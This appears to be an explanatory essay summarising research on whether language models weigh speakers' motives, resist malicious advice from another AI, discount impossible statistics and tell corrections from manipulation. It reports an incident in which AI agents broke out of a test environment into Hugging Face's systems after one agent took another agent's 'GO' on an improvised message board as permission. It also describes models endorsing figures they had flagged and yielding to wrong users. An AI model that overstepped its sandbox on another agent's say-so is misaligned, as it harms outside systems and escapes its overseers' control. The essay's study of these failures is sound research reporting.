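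Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models take account of a speaker's motives. They compared the models with a mathematical account of a rational listener, in which a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless). Suppose a broker earns $100 if a client buys a fund that will lose her $50. If λ is 0.5, the sum is −25 + 50 = 25, so he recommends it. If λ is 0.8, it is −40 + 20 = −20, so he doesn't. A rational listener reasons backwards from this and gives less weight to a recommendation when the speaker cares little about her or has a large commission at stake.

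In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, four leading models followed this pattern closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. Three models designed to reason at length did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72. The researchers then gave three of the leading models transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorships, and their correlations fell below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31.

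The YouTube test measured whether a model's rating of a product was consistent with its own ratings of the channel's trustworthiness and incentives, not whether the product was good. A model might have had other sensible reasons for its rating. The models are also old, but tests of newer ones have found related weaknesses.

### When an AI takes bad advice

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent had concluded in its written reasoning that it should not attack real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and ran the code, apparently without asking who had the right to authorize it.

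Robinson and colleagues studied this kind of failure in six recent models. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the one software change that fixed a security flaw. Another AI that knew the right answer gave them either helpful or malicious advice. The table shows the average share of tasks the models completed, calculated from the changes the researchers report.

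| | Helpful advice | Malicious advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91% | 31% |
| Reminder that the advice might be manipulative | 76% | 49% |
| Separate evaluation of the advice | 74% | 67% |

Without advice, the models completed about 71 per cent. They did much worse with malicious advice, although they could usually recognize a bad suggestion when the researchers asked them to rate it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated malicious suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the adviser too readily, and suggest that training on people's ratings may have made the models too agreeable.

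For the protection in the last row, the researchers had the model choose an action without seeing the advice. In a separate query, the model rated the suggested action without seeing the adviser's arguments. The researchers then used a formula to update an estimate of how useful the adviser was and compare it with the model's own expected success rate.

This worked well against malicious advice, but mostly by making the model ignore its adviser. Helpful advice had raised performance by about 20 points, and fewer than three of those remained. The formula helps explain the loss, because it starts the adviser's estimated usefulness at 0.5, and one suggestion that the model rates at 0.5 raises it to only 0.56. A model that estimates its own chance of success at 70 per cent would switch to the adviser's choice only after four such suggestions in a row, but the shopping and software tasks involved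 only one decision. The study had only 24 tasks, four of them involving websites, so the figures for particular models are rough.

### Spotting a false statistic and believing it anyway

An AI reader may also fail to use what it knows when it compares several sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates. In one example, three sources put customer retention at about 82 per cent, and the fourth, an analyst, put it at 49 per cent, with an error range of 48.97 to 49.03. A sample of 2,400 customers would give a range about four percentage points wide, so the analyst's figures were impossible.

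When the models were told to review the statistics in a retention claim like this by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. In the chat, however, they gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley measured this weight on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources (82 per cent), to 1, where it adopted the analyst's figure (49 per cent). An estimate of 60 per cent would score (82 − 60) ÷ (82 − 49) = 0.67. When added to a description of the analyst's method, impossible statistics raised the analyst's influence by about 74 per cent as much as valid ones did. This was partly because the models failed to recognise some flaws, as the average includes marketing statistics with a subtler flaw that they rarely caught even in isolation.

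Some models endorsed the analyst even after noticing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible retention figures in its reasoning in 29 per cent of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those.

The researchers also tried giving the models a checklist of the exact statistical flaws to look for. They conclude that instructions like this produced only blanket scepticism. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging:

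| Weight given to the analyst | Impossible statistics: no checklist | With checklist | Valid statistics: no checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

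The first three models trusted valid statistics less, but their trust in impossible ones fell much more. The gap in trust between the two widened for all six models. In practice, though, nobody can list a document's flaws before reading it.

### Telling a correction from manipulation

A vigilant reader also has to accept good corrections. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models on questions they had consistently answered right and on others they had consistently answered wrong. Simulated users pushed for a wrong answer in the first case and the right answer in the second, using the same kinds of pressure. The researchers measured discrimination as

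d′ = z(share of good corrections accepted) − z(share of bad ones accepted)

where z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A model that accepts 80 per cent of good corrections and 20 per cent of bad ones scores about 1.7. One that accepts 95 and 85 per cent scores only 0.6, even though it corrects more of its own mistakes.

The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to a wrong user at most 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 gave in to nearly everyone, right or wrong. When users cited a textbook that the model couldn't consult, five of the seven gave in more readily and four became worse at telling good corrections from bad. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the titles could have used them to tell which users were right.

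Telling the models to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made them less likely to change their answers at all or had little effect. Of the three models tested, only Llama got better at telling good corrections from bad ones. The instruction reduced how often it gave in to a wrong user who claimed expertise from 97 per cent to 11 per cent, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted good corrections from 99 per cent to 38 per cent.

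Models that gave way in conversation were often firmer when asked to take an action. In a second test, users pressed the models to change the email address on an account without valid verification. Five models, including Llama, never made the change. The models had a clear rule and a system message showing whether the user had passed verification, which probably made refusing much easier than judging a disputed fact.

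### Who checks the checker?

A second AI that warns the buyer about a doubtful answer also has no standing in her village. It probably loses nothing by being wrong, and its developer may replace it next month. If she couldn't judge the first assistant's answer about the stiff leg, she may not be able to judge the warning either.

A second assistant's opinion can still help if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose the first assistant gets about 10 per cent of answers wrong and the second misses a fifth of those mistakes. About 2 per cent of all answers would then be wrong and go undetected. If both assistants learned from similar texts and share most of their gaps, the second might miss four-fifths of the mistakes, which would raise the figure to 8 per cent. Two assistants with different names may even run on the same model, in which case their agreement is very weak evidence that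 the answer is right.

She can avoid this circularity only by using evidence that doesn't depend on either system, such as a vet's examination or the animal's gait a week later. A checker that finds the vet's report and shows her the relevant passage is therefore more useful than one that only labels the answer reliable.

People can also test a checker on claims whose truth they already know. This could take a single user months, but an assessor could test a new version on hundreds of true and false claims within hours of its release. Such testing would largely solve the problem of updates for subjects with known answers. The buyer would still have to hear the result and believe the assessor.
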